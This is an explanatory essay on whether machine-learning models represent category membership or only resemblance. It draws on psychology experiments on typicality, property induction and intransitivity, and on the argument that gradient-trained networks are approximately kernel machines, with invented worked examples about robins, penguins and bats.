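# Do learned models represent what kind of thing something is, or only what it resembles?

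## What is the difference between resembling a category and belonging to it?

A person, an animal or a machine categorises different things by sorting them into groups and treating the members of each group alike. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists recognition, inference and naming among the uses of categorisation. For example, an animal recognises a new substance as food, and someone who takes an object for an apple expects it to bruise when dropped.

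Machine-learning models categorise things too. A language model learns from text, mostly by predicting the next piece of it, and an image model learns from pictures, often with labels or captions attached. Their makers rarely give them a definition of "bird", yet such models can label a photograph of a robin or answer that a robin is a bird. These correct answers don't show whether a model represents what kind of thing a robin is or only its resemblance to other things called birds.

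A robin belongs to the category "bird" and looks like a bird. A penguin also belongs, although it cannot fly and spends much of its life swimming. A bat has wings, flies, and is about the size of a small bird, but it is a mammal. A chair neither belongs to the category nor resembles its members. Robins and chairs can be sorted by looks alone without a mistake, so the penguin and the bat are more useful for showing whether someone is judging by membership or by resemblance. Psychologists use "typicality" to mean how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. The penguin is an atypical bird, and the bat is a lookalike, which resembles birds without being one.

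### The logic of membership

Category membership means that an item belongs to a category, regardless of what it looks like or what people usually mention it with. Categories can contain other categories. "Bird" is the parent category of "robin", which linguists call its hypernym, and "animal" is the parent category of "bird". A taxonomy is a set of categories ordered by the relation "is a kind of".

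Belonging to a category follows a strict logic. It is transitive: if every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal, then every robin is an animal, and the same holds for longer chains. It runs one way, since every robin is a bird but many birds are not robins. It also allows property inheritance, which means inferring that what is true of a category is true of its members. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012), in *Concepts and Categories*, illustrate this with xylem, a tissue that carries water in plants. Anyone who knows that all trees contain xylem and that hawthorns are trees can deduce that hawthorns contain xylem.

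The word "is" can mislead. Tweety is a robin, and the robin is a species, but Tweety is not a species. Belonging to one category guarantees belonging to another only if every member of the first is also a member of the second. Likewise, members are guaranteed to inherit a property from their category only if every member has it. People readily say both "birds have feathers" and "birds fly", but only the first is true of penguins.

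In 1967, Ross Quillian built this kind of hierarchy into a computer model of memory. As Rips and colleagues describe it, the model stores properties common to all animals with "animal", those general among birds with "bird", and exceptions such as the ostrich's flightlessness with "ostrich". It has no separate entry for the fact that canaries are animals, but derives it by moving up from "canary" to "bird" to "animal". Category membership in such a system depends on position in the hierarchy and not on resemblance.

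### Likeness comes in degrees

Similarity is how alike two items are on some measure, such as people's ratings, a count of common features, or the distance between two points in a space. It has no natural cut-off, and if A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A need not be similar to C. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) adapts an example from William James in which Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Likewise, a robin is like a bat in size and flight, and a bat is like a mouse in its fur, but a robin is not much like a mouse.

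Direction doesn't separate membership from similarity either, because Tversky's experiments show that similarity judgments can also be asymmetric. He gave 69 Israeli students pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other, and asked which phrasing they preferred. Sixty-six chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. Two further groups of 77 then rated 21 such pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries swapped between the groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse.

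Tversky explained this by treating each item as a set of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(features of both) − α·f(features of a alone) − β·f(features of b alone)

where f measures how much a set of features stands out and θ, α and β are weights. People attend more to the subject of the comparison, so α exceeds β. Suppose that two items have three features in common, that the obscure one has one further feature and the prominent one has four, and that θ, α and β are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The obscure item's similarity to the prominent one is 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4, and the reverse comparison gives 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4.

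A lopsided response is weak evidence of a taxonomy, because word frequency can also produce lopsided responses. People are more likely to answer "leopard" with "tiger" than "tiger" with "leopard", and Tversky notes that the usual explanation is that "tiger" is the more common word. A model that moves readily from "robin" to "bird" and less readily back may have learned only that "bird" is more common. A model is less likely to show transitivity and inheritance by accident.

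### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

The oldest psychological account of how people categorize things holds that a category has defining conditions. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an introductory text, describes these as features that are necessary, meaning everything in the category has them, and jointly sufficient, meaning anything with all of them belongs. This works well for "triangle" but not for most everyday words. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that nothing seems common to all games. Similarly, a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog, so having four legs is not a necessary feature. The account also treats every member of a category as an equally good example, so it can't explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

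In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch proposed that a category forms around a prototype, a summary of what its members are generally like, and that an item belongs if it is similar enough to that summary. Canaries fly, sing and build nests, while penguins don't fly or sing and have fewer of the usual bird properties overall, so canaries should be the more typical birds. Rosch and Mervis report that people can reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of a category, and that these ratings predict performance in several tasks.

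The prototype account needs a similarity threshold for membership, but there can be cases that no threshold classifies correctly. Suppose the bat scores 0.6 for similarity to the bird prototype and the penguin scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 admits only the bat, 0.3 admits both, and 0.7 excludes both. No threshold admits the penguin and excludes the bat, because any threshold low enough to admit the less similar animal also admits the more similar one. The only solution is to change how similarity is measured.

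The exemplar account drops the summary. People remember individual examples, or exemplars, and compare a new item with all of them. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, builds on a model that Medin and Schaffer published in 1978. The probability of putting item i in category J is

P(J | i) = (sum of s(i, j) over the examples j in J) ÷ (sum of s(i, k) over the examples k in every category)

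with s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j)), where d is the distance between two items. The exponential makes similarity fall away fast: an identical example contributes 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 0.37, and one at distance 4 contributes 0.02. Nosofsky also multiplies each term by how often the example appeared in training, which the following illustration leaves out.

In an invented example, a learner remembers two birds and two mammals and notices only how much an animal flies (scored 0 to 3) and how big it is (0 to 2). The learner then sees a bat, which scores 2 for flight and 0 for size, and calculates its distance from each remembered animal by adding the differences on the two scales.

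| Remembered animal | Category | Flight | Size | Distance from bat | Similarity to bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Bird | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Gull | Bird | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Mouse | Mammal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Dog | Mammal | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.018 |

The birds sum to 0.503 and the mammals to 0.154, so the probability of "bird" is 0.503 ÷ 0.657, or about 77%. The same calculation gives a penguin, with 0 for flight and 1 for size, about an 8% probability of "bird", so the learner gets both hard cases wrong.

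One easy repair is to let the learner store a single bat with the label "mammal". A second bat with the same scores then matches it exactly, which adds 1 to the mammal sum and lowers the second bat's probability of being called a bird to 30%. Another easy repair is to add feathers as a further scale with a weight of 3. The bat's probability of being called a bird then falls to 14% and the penguin's rises to 65%, with no bat or penguin in memory. Nosofsky allows for something like this when he discusses selective attention, which changes how alike the examples are.

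A system can classify a well-known lookalike correctly because its training data included that lookalike. A system that relies only on similarity can still identify category members well if it weights the right features. It is harder to establish where those weights come from and whether they still work on an animal unlike any in the training data.

Behaviour often doesn't show which account is correct. In a 1977 experiment that Nosofsky reanalysed, people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs, and then classified the two prototypes most confidently, although they had never seen them in training. A stored summary could explain this, but an exemplar model with one adjustable number and no stored summary predicted the order of the classification ratings with a rank correlation of 0.95.

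### When likeness and membership come apart

If people categorized purely by similarity, they would always put an item in the category it resembles more. Rips (1989), in *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization*, tested this by asking people to imagine a round object about three inches across, halfway between the largest American quarter they could think of and the smallest pizza. Most said the object was a pizza (63%, by one later account). A three-inch pizza is odd, but a three-inch quarter is close to impossible because quarters come in only one size. People did not favor the pizza when asked which of the two the object was more similar to. The same later account reports that 69% chose the quarter, while Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, describes the similarity judgments as about equal.

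The effect appeared only under some conditions. Smith and Sloman (1994) failed to reproduce it when people chose in silence. When they had people think aloud, as Rips had done, 67% of category choices went to the variable category (the pizza, in this example), compared with 50% of similarity choices. They then added a detail typical of the other category, such as a silver colour, and the difference nearly disappeared: 77% classified the object with the quarters and 74% found it more similar to them.

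Hampton adds that a similarity account can accommodate the original result. People who have handled quarters and eaten pizzas know how much each varies in diameter, so they can give diameter a heavy weight for coins and a light one for pizzas. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, likewise argue that a single exemplar model can account for dissociations of this type. The coin and pizza result therefore shows that plain resemblance is not enough, though people may still be using some form of resemblance.

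Frank Keil's 1989 experiments are a stronger test of this difference because the likeness in them is nearly complete. According to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, Keil told children a story in which a raccoon changes step by step until it is black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. He then asked whether the animal was a raccoon or a skunk. Older children tended to answer that it was still a raccoon, while the youngest often accepted that it had become a skunk. Keil told similar stories about artefacts, such as a tyre made into something else, and even the older children generally accepted that these objects had changed category.

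Adults are less consistent about this than the raccoon example suggests. In a similar story used by Rips, an accident makes a bird-like creature look like an insect. His participants rated it more similar to an insect but marginally more likely to be a bird. In new versions run by Zachary Estes and Hampton, this difference disappeared when each person answered only one of the questions. A large majority then put the creature in whichever category it now looked like, even when told that its offspring were bird-like. The difference returned when each person answered both questions side by side, perhaps because two questions in a row invite two different answers. So people can separate membership from likeness, but their answers depend a good deal on how the questions are asked. Whether they make this separation when reasoning about birds and robins is another question. Wording will probably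 also affect how a language model answers the same questions.

### What settles the matter

The raccoon question seems to have a right answer because raccoons are a kind, a category thought to be held together by something beyond surface likeness, such as common descent or function. Penguins are birds because they share an ancestry with robins, and bats are most closely related to other mammals. Similarly, an atom is gold if it has 79 protons. Iron pyrites looks like gold but is not made of such atoms.

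Naturalists once grouped whales with fish because of where they live and how they look, and moved them after learning that whales breathe air and suckle their young. One could say that a deeper criterion replaced likeness. Hampton would say instead that, given everything known about it, the whale is more similar to a mammal. Both descriptions classify whales as mammals, so the example can't show which is right. They could disagree about an organism that thoroughly resembles one group but descends from another, and biologists who classify by descent would go by its ancestry.

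Many categories have no such hidden fact. Astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006, though Pluto itself had not changed. "Tree" names a way of growing that evolved separately in many plant lineages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science retells an old Buddhist dialogue in which the monk Nagasena asks a king what makes his chariot a chariot, and concludes that the name is a convention for parts that work together. Much the same is true of chairs. Some categories also have vague boundaries. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* asks whether a rug is furniture, and notes that the same person might answer differently on different days.

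A test can show that a model is wrong to call a bat a bird, because a zoologist can confirm the mistake. But a model that doesn't count rugs as furniture may only have learned from its training text to use the word more narrowly.

### Inside a trained model

Researchers have to infer what lies behind a person's answer, but they can directly read the numbers that a trained model computes. A neural network, the type of program behind current language and image models, passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input. For the word "robin" in a sentence, a large language model produces a list of thousands of numbers at every layer, and the lists change with the surrounding words.

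A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The usual measure of similarity between two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 1), the cosine is 0.71 for a and b, 0.71 for b and c, and 0 for a and c. As with Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, the first resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first does not resemble the third.

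Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so "robin" is exactly as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "robin". A high cosine between the two therefore cannot by itself represent the fact that a robin is a kind of bird. Other properties of the vectors might, such as the direction of the difference between them or the region of the space they lie in.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To look for "bird", a researcher might collect the activations h for several hundred animal names, label each name as bird or not, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the birds and negative for the rest. The researcher then tests whether the same weights correctly sort names not used in training, including penguins and bats. Probing doesn't change the model, so a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

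An intervention can test whether a direction in a model's activations represents membership in a category by changing the activations while the model is running. A researcher might take a direction v that appears to stand for "bird" and add a multiple of it to the activation h for "bat", giving h + αv. Before making the change, the researcher predicts that if v carries membership, the model should complete "a bat is a kind of" with "bird" and also start to say that bats have feathers and lay eggs.

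## Do people judge by membership or by similarity?

Many tests of category knowledge in language models began as experiments on people. For example, Misra adapted two of them for 19 language models in *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*. Researchers therefore usually compare a model's answers with human results, but people don't reason about categories quite as a taxonomist would.

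### Looking things up in a tree

In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that human memory works like Quillian's earlier computer model, which stores facts in a hierarchy of linked categories. If following each link takes time, people should be slower to confirm that a canary is an animal, which takes two steps, than that it is a bird, which takes one.

Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and timed their responses. People took longer when the two terms were further apart in the tree, which psychologists call the distance effect. *Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012) reports that later researchers often failed to find this effect, partly because familiarity and word associations also affect response times. For example, someone who knows a lot about killer whales may remember that they breathe air rather than infer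 it from the fact that they are mammals.

Typicality is a bigger problem for the tree. "Robin" and "penguin" are both one link below "bird", so people should confirm that each is a bird equally fast, but they are faster with typical members like robins. In a rival model that Smith, Shoben and Rips published in 1974, people compare the features of the two concepts. This is easier for a robin because it has more of the usual bird features than a penguin does. Under this model, people could also confirm "a penguin is an animal" faster than "a penguin is a bird", if penguins have more in common with the typical animal than with the typical bird. The tree rules this out because its route from "penguin" to "animal" passes through "bird".

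Murphy and colleagues taught people invented categories to remove the influence of old knowledge. In the first experiment, people studied coloured shapes with nested properties (all the shapes of one colour might share a texture, for example) and then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". The second used nested categories of artificial bugs, and the third taught a whole tree of new categories. None of these three experiments produced the response times that the tree predicts. The distance effect appeared only in the fourth, in which people learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names and so had little to use except the links. The researchers concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

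In everyday life, people sometimes have little choice but to judge by membership. Murphy and colleagues imagine hearing that a friend has bought a muffelet, a new kind of dog. Nobody has any stored features for muffelets, but just from being told it's a dog, everyone would expect it to have four legs and wouldn't be surprised if it chewed slippers.

### From birds to penguins

In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman tested how people extend a property from a category to its members. In experiments of this type, people read a premise such as "birds have the T9 hormone" and judge whether a conclusion such as "robins have the T9 hormone" follows. The property is unfamiliar, so they can't answer from memory. According to *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024), Sloman's participants were more willing to extend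 a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

A tree with strict inheritance can't produce this difference, because a robin and a penguin would each inherit a new property stored with "bird" through a single link. The participants accepted that penguins are birds, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Sloman concluded that people may make these inferences without consulting a stored taxonomy. They may just compute how similar the two categories are, which usually gives the same answers as a taxonomy.

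He already had a model that worked this way. As Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, describe it, the strength of an argument depends on the proportion of the conclusion category's features that the premise category also has. If each feature is simply present or absent, then for a single premise

strength = (features that premise and conclusion have in common) ÷ (features of the conclusion)

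Suppose "bird" has six features: feathers, a beak, laying eggs, flying, living in trees and being small. This list is invented, but it shows what the model can and can't distinguish.

| Conclusion | Features in common with "bird" | Other features | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | All six | Red breast | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Penguin | Feathers, beak, lays eggs | Swims, stands upright, lives in colonies | 3/6 = 0.50 |
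| Bat | Flies, lives in trees, small | Fur, suckles its young, active at night | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The calculation reproduces Sloman's finding without using a tree, since the robin scores higher than the penguin. But it also gives the bat the same score as the penguin. Comparing robins with penguins can't show whether people make that mistake, because both are birds. Sloman's result is therefore good evidence that similarity affects inheritance, but much weaker evidence that membership plays no part.

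### Better and worse even numbers

Many psychologists took graded answers as a sign that a category has no sharp boundary. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested this in *What some concepts might not be* by running Rosch's typicality experiments on categories with sharp boundaries: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. They also included fruit, sports, vegetables and vehicles.

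In their first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, and their ratings were graded for odd and even numbers as well as for fruit. In the second, people confirmed membership faster for the better examples in both types of category. In the third, new participants first judged whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said categories such as "odd number" were well defined, but still gave graded ratings for them. In related work, educated adults have called 400 a better even number than 798, though both are divisible by two.

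Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have two parts: a core that determines membership, and a procedure for identifying members quickly. For even numbers, the core might be divisibility by two, while the procedure might pick out small, round or familiar numbers more readily. They don't regard this as a full theory of concepts, and they argue that lists of features can't adequately describe mental categories in general. But their experiments are enough to show that graded answers don't imply graded membership. People rate 400 a better example of an even number than 798 even though they know both are even, so hesitating over penguins doesn't mean they doubt that penguins are birds.

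The same applies to any other system that gives graded answers. If it scores robins above penguins, we can't conclude from that whether it represents membership.

Asking people about membership more than once helps distinguish a poor example of a category from a doubtful member, which a typicality rating alone doesn't do. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 Princeton undergraduates decide in more than one session whether items belonged to categories, while a separate group rated typicality. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds. So whether bookends are furniture is unsettled, whereas anyone who understands even numbers would give the same answer about 798 each time.

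### Similarity within a category

Osherson and colleagues published a model in 1990 that uses both similarity and a taxonomy. They were mainly interested in arguments that go sideways or upwards, such as from robins to geese or from robins to all birds. In their similarity-coverage model,

strength = α · sim(premises, conclusion) + (1 − α) · coverage

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Coverage measures how well the premises represent the smallest category that contains both the premises and the conclusion. To calculate it, one takes each member of that category, finds its similarity to the nearest premise, and averages the results.

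In the following invented example, there are only four kinds of bird, and each row gives one bird's similarity to all four.

| | Robin | Sparrow | Goose | Penguin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 |

If α is 0.5 and robins have some new property, the strength of the conclusion that geese have it too is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.575. If penguins have the property instead, the strength is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.475, or about 0.49. Robins and penguins are equally similar to geese here, but the argument from robins is stronger because robins are more like birds in general. People likewise find an argument from sparrows to geese more convincing than one from penguins to geese.

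The coverage term also explains why varied evidence can be more convincing. Adding sparrows to robins as a second premise raises the coverage of "bird" from 0.65 to only 0.675, because sparrows and robins resemble the same birds. Adding penguins instead raises it to 0.85.

The model can also account for an error in people's reasoning. People tend to find the argument from robins to all birds stronger than the argument from robins to ostriches, which psychologists call the inclusion fallacy. If every bird has the property, then every ostrich has it, so the conclusion about all birds can't be more probable than the one about ostriches. In the example above, the argument from robins to penguins scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.425. If a robin's similarity to birds in general is 0.65, the argument from robins to all birds scores 0.65. People who make this mistake usually know that ostriches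 are birds but don't use that knowledge when they compare the two arguments.

The evidence for coverage is mixed. A mouse is a more typical mammal than a bat, so coverage predicts that an argument from mice to bats will seem stronger than one from bats to mice. Osherson and colleagues found that people split evenly when asked to choose between the two arguments, and that their probability ratings did not differ significantly.

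Unlike Sloman's model, this one requires a taxonomy, because a person has to know that bats and mice are both mammals to know which animals to average over. But both models can account for many of the same judgments, so a good fit doesn't show whether people use a stored taxonomy.

### Car seats, chairs and furniture

*A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) found that membership judgments, like similarity judgments, can be unreliable. Twenty students rated whether 80 objects belonged to narrower categories such as "chair", and whether the same objects were furniture. They also rated whether chairs, beds, lamps, shelves and cases were furniture. If "is a kind of" is transitive, anyone who accepts that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture should accept that a car seat is furniture. Ten students accepted the first two statements but rejected the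 third, while eight accepted all three.

Among the cases where a student counted the narrower category as furniture, 22% were intransitive in this way. A second experiment with 22 students and eight general categories, including tools, sports and pets, gave 21%. The effect is real and consistent, since the same objects tended to cause it for different people. But these percentages don't measure how often people reason intransitively in daily life, because Hampton picked objects that he expected to cause the effect and designed about a quarter of the first set to do so.

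Hampton concluded that changes in word meaning could explain the intransitive answers for no more than about half of the objects. A car headlight may be a lamp in one sense of the word, while only lamps in another sense are furniture. If so, people who kept to one sense throughout should have denied that the headlight was a lamp. Hampton checked the 44 objects that between a quarter and three quarters of people had treated intransitively. Of the other answers about these objects, 230 rejected the object from both categories, as this explanation predicts, but 232 accepted it in both.

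Hampton's explanation is that people hear "chairs are furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture". Chairs have enough in common with furniture to count as furniture, and car seats have enough in common with chairs to count as chairs, but the shared features may differ. For instance, car seats share a back and something to sit on with chairs, but they aren't found in homes as furniture is. This explanation fits the students' answers at the end of the second experiment, when they were just as sure of the general statements as before, even though they had rated the counterexamples in between.

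Some of the examples strongly support his reading. All 17 people who accepted that birds are pets classed a vulture as a bird and not as a pet. They surely meant that people keep some birds as pets, which implies nothing about vultures. Hampton himself expects that most of his students would have said no if asked whether all chairs are furniture, and he doesn't accuse them of being illogical. Hampton's results are therefore evidence that people don't automatically treat every category statement as an "all" statement, but they don't show that people are unable to reason from an "all" statement.

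The same ambiguity affects property inheritance. Someone who takes "birds have the T9 hormone" to describe most birds has good reason to be less sure about penguins, which are exceptions in other ways too. This explanation works only when the premise leaves out "all" or "every".

Most of Hampton's categories also depend on use, and it is unclear how far his findings extend to kinds such as birds, where common descent determines membership. But folk names for plants show something similar. Hampton cites an earlier report that people call a scrub oak an oak, and an oak a kind of tree, but don't call a scrub oak a tree.

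### Membership as a gate

One way to reconcile these results is a two-part hypothesis: membership decides whether a person draws an inference from a category, and similarity decides how strongly. If m is 1 for members and 0 for everything else, and s is an item's similarity to the category, the strength of the inference is

strength = m · g(s)

where g is always positive and rises with s. The table compares this with the simpler accounts, for a new property of birds.

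| Conclusion | Tree alone | Similarity alone | Membership and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | Full strength | Strong | Strong |
| Penguins | Full strength | Weaker | Weaker |
| Bats | None | Possibly as strong as for penguins | None |
| Chairs | None | Very weak | None |

Sloman's experiment with robins and penguins counts against strict inheritance in a tree but fits both of the other accounts. Only items like the bat can distinguish between those two, and the human evidence on such items is mostly indirect. The studies by Rips and Keil show that people can keep an animal in its category after its appearance has changed, but participants judged what the animal was, not which new properties it would inherit.

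Response times give some support to the idea that people use two processes to categorise things. Murphy and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Hampton found that how readily people named an item when asked for members of a category and how typical the item was independently affected how fast people categorised it. One manipulation removed the first effect and another altered the second. This suggests that people draw on stored associations as well as compare features. But a stored association between "robin" and "bird" need not be knowledge that robins are birds, since people also associate "dog" with "bone".

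*The Representation of Coordinate Relations in Lexical Semantic Memory* comes closer to a test with lookalikes. The study timed people as they confirmed true category statements mixed with different kinds of false ones. People confirmed the true statements more slowly when the false ones paired an item with a neighbouring category, as in "a robin is a fish", than when they paired unrelated words. The slowdown was smaller when the false statements paired two items at the same level, as in "a robin is a sparrow", even though those two words are more similar, so difficulty didn't simply follow similarity. Typicality also mattered more when the false statements named a neighbouring category, which suggests that people rely more on likeness when they have to tell nearby categories apart.

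People's beliefs about a category can also change how they generalise from identical examples. In *Information about the logical structure of a category affects generalization*, Pothos, Chater and Stewart gave two groups the same training items under different category labels. They found that the logical structure conveyed by the label affected which new items people accepted. Similarity between the items can't explain that difference unless the label also changed how people compared them.

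The strict form of the two-part hypothesis is probably too strong. People readily extend a property from robins to geese, although geese are not a kind of robin, so someone who hears that birds have a hormone might well give bats some chance of having it too. The property matters as well, and a fact about wing muscles should carry over to bats more easily than a fact about eggs. A more plausible version is

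strength = a + b·m + c·s

with b and c both above zero. On this version, similarity makes an inference stronger for members and non-members alike, but a member gets an extra boost that an equally similar non-member doesn't. If people relied on similarity alone, b would be zero.

Estimating b requires a crossed test, in which some non-members are at least as similar to the category as some of its members. Rodriguez and colleagues ran such a test on language models and suggest that their findings could lead to new experiments on people. On one of their similarity measures, which comes from human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out, bees score 0.92 for similarity to birds and penguins only 0.82. If people who are told about a new hormone in birds expect it in penguins more than in bees, similarity as measured here can't be the reason.

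## Can a system trained only on examples represent more than similarity to them?

A crossed test like the one Rodriguez and colleagues ran is informative only if it could come out either way. According to one argument, it couldn't, because training gives a model only examples, so all the model can do with a bat is compare it with those examples. If so, no trained model could give category members a boost beyond what their similarity explains.

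Domingos (2020) put this argument in mathematical form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. He claims that the output of any model trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is approximately a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples.

### A network as a sum of comparisons

A kernel machine scores a new input x by comparing it with training examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

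f(x) = a₁·K(x, x₁) + a₂·K(x, x₂) + … + b

K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each a is the positive or negative weight of one example, and b is a constant. The exemplar account of human categories has much the same form. Domingos argues that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, which he describes as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction".

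This is surprising because a network doesn't store its examples. It stores only its weights, the adjustable numbers in its layers. But each example leaves a trace in the weights. Suppose a network gives pictures a score for "bird", and its score for a picture of a robin is too low. Gradient descent first finds the gradient ∇f(robin), which lists how much the score would rise for a small increase in each weight. It then moves the weights a little in that direction:

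change in weights = ε · e · ∇f(robin)

where ε is the step size and e is how far the score fell short. This also changes the score of every other picture. For a penguin, the change is approximately

change in f(penguin) = ε · e · (∇f(penguin) · ∇f(robin))

The dot product in brackets is large if the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way. If they depend on entirely different weights, the dot product is zero, and training on the robin does not change the penguin's score.

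Training changes the penguin's score only through such steps, so its final score is its starting score plus the sum of all these changes. If the steps are infinitely small, the sum becomes an integral, and Domingos rearranges it into the form of a kernel machine with

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt

taken along the path that the weights follow during training. He calls this the path kernel. Here b is the score before training, and aᵢ is an average of the error signal from example i.

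The path matters because the gradients change as the weights do. The dot product of the gradients for a robin and a bat might be 3 early in training and −1 later, and the kernel adds up both values. Two networks with the same training data but different starting weights follow different paths, so they can end up with different measures of similarity.

Some objections to this result are technical, and the basic claim has held up fairly well against them. In an ordinary kernel machine, each example has a fixed weight, but here aᵢ and b depend on the new input, as Domingos acknowledges. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, note that his formula therefore lacks the standard form. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that training with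 practical step sizes departs noticeably from the idealised path. But they also proved an exact version for classifiers that initially give every input the same output and are trained with a common loss. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to training methods people actually use, such as Adam, though only for the network's average output and with a small error.

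I think its generality is a bigger problem for the argument.

The derivation uses little more than the chain rule of calculus, so it applies to any differentiable model trained this way, whatever that model has learned. Suppose training produced a network with an internal switch for "bird" that was on for penguins and off for bats. That network's scores would also equal a sum of comparisons with training examples, so the theorem can't rule out such a switch. The theorem describes how the examples shaped the weights, and the network doesn't compute the gradients or the kernel when it classifies a picture.

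### The output layer as a set of prototypes

A similar argument starts from the last step of a network's calculation. Most classifiers end in a linear output layer, which takes the final activation h and gives each category c the score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where w_c is a vector that belongs to the category and b_c is a constant. Language models usually end in the same way, with one vector for each word or piece of a word that they can produce.

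This amounts to comparing h with a prototype. The squared distance between h and w_c is

|h − w_c|² = |h|² − 2(w_c · h) + |w_c|²

and |h|² is the same for every category. If b_c equals −½|w_c|², the category with the highest score is therefore the one whose vector is nearest to h. Other values of b_c just give some categories a head start.

These vectors also come from examples. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) states that the weight vector of a kernel machine is a weighted sum of its training points, as represented in the machine's feature space. Since some of the weights can be negative, the vector for "bird" may exaggerate whatever separates birds from everything else instead of representing an average bird.

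The output layer compares the prototype with h, which the earlier layers compute from the picture, not with the picture itself. Those layers therefore determine whether a bat ends up closer to the bird prototype than a penguin does.

### Similarity in a space that training has shaped

In the following invented example, a network receives yes-or-no descriptions of animals and turns each one into two numbers, the values of the network's hidden layer. The first number is 4 if the animal is warm-blooded and lays eggs, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the animal flies, and 0 otherwise. "Flies", "small" and "lives in woodland" are three separate features, although they share a column in the table.

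| Animal | Flies, small, lives in woodland | Warm-blooded | Lays eggs | Suckles its young | Features that differ from robin | Hidden layer | Distance from robin in hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | (4, 1) | 0 |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| Bat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Bee | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
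| Platypus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | (4, 0) | 1 |

In the descriptions, the bat and the bee are both more similar to the robin than the penguin is. In the hidden layer, the penguin is close to the robin, while the bat and the bee are far away. If the output layer's vector for "bird" is (1, 0) and its constant is −2, the robin and the penguin both score 2, and the bat and the bee both score −2. This score can be described as a comparison with a prototype, but it is also just the first hidden number minus 2.

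The platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, so this network places it exactly where it places the penguin, with the same score of 2. The description of the platypus includes suckling its young, but the hidden layer has lost that information. If the training data contained no platypus, no error would have corrected this. A learned space can therefore sort all the familiar animals correctly while relying on a cue that only tends to go with membership in a category.

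Saying that a model uses "only" similarity rules nothing out unless one specifies the measure of similarity. For example, one could define the similarity between two animals as 1 if both are birds or neither is, and 0 otherwise. A model that used this measure would perfectly distinguish birds from other animals.

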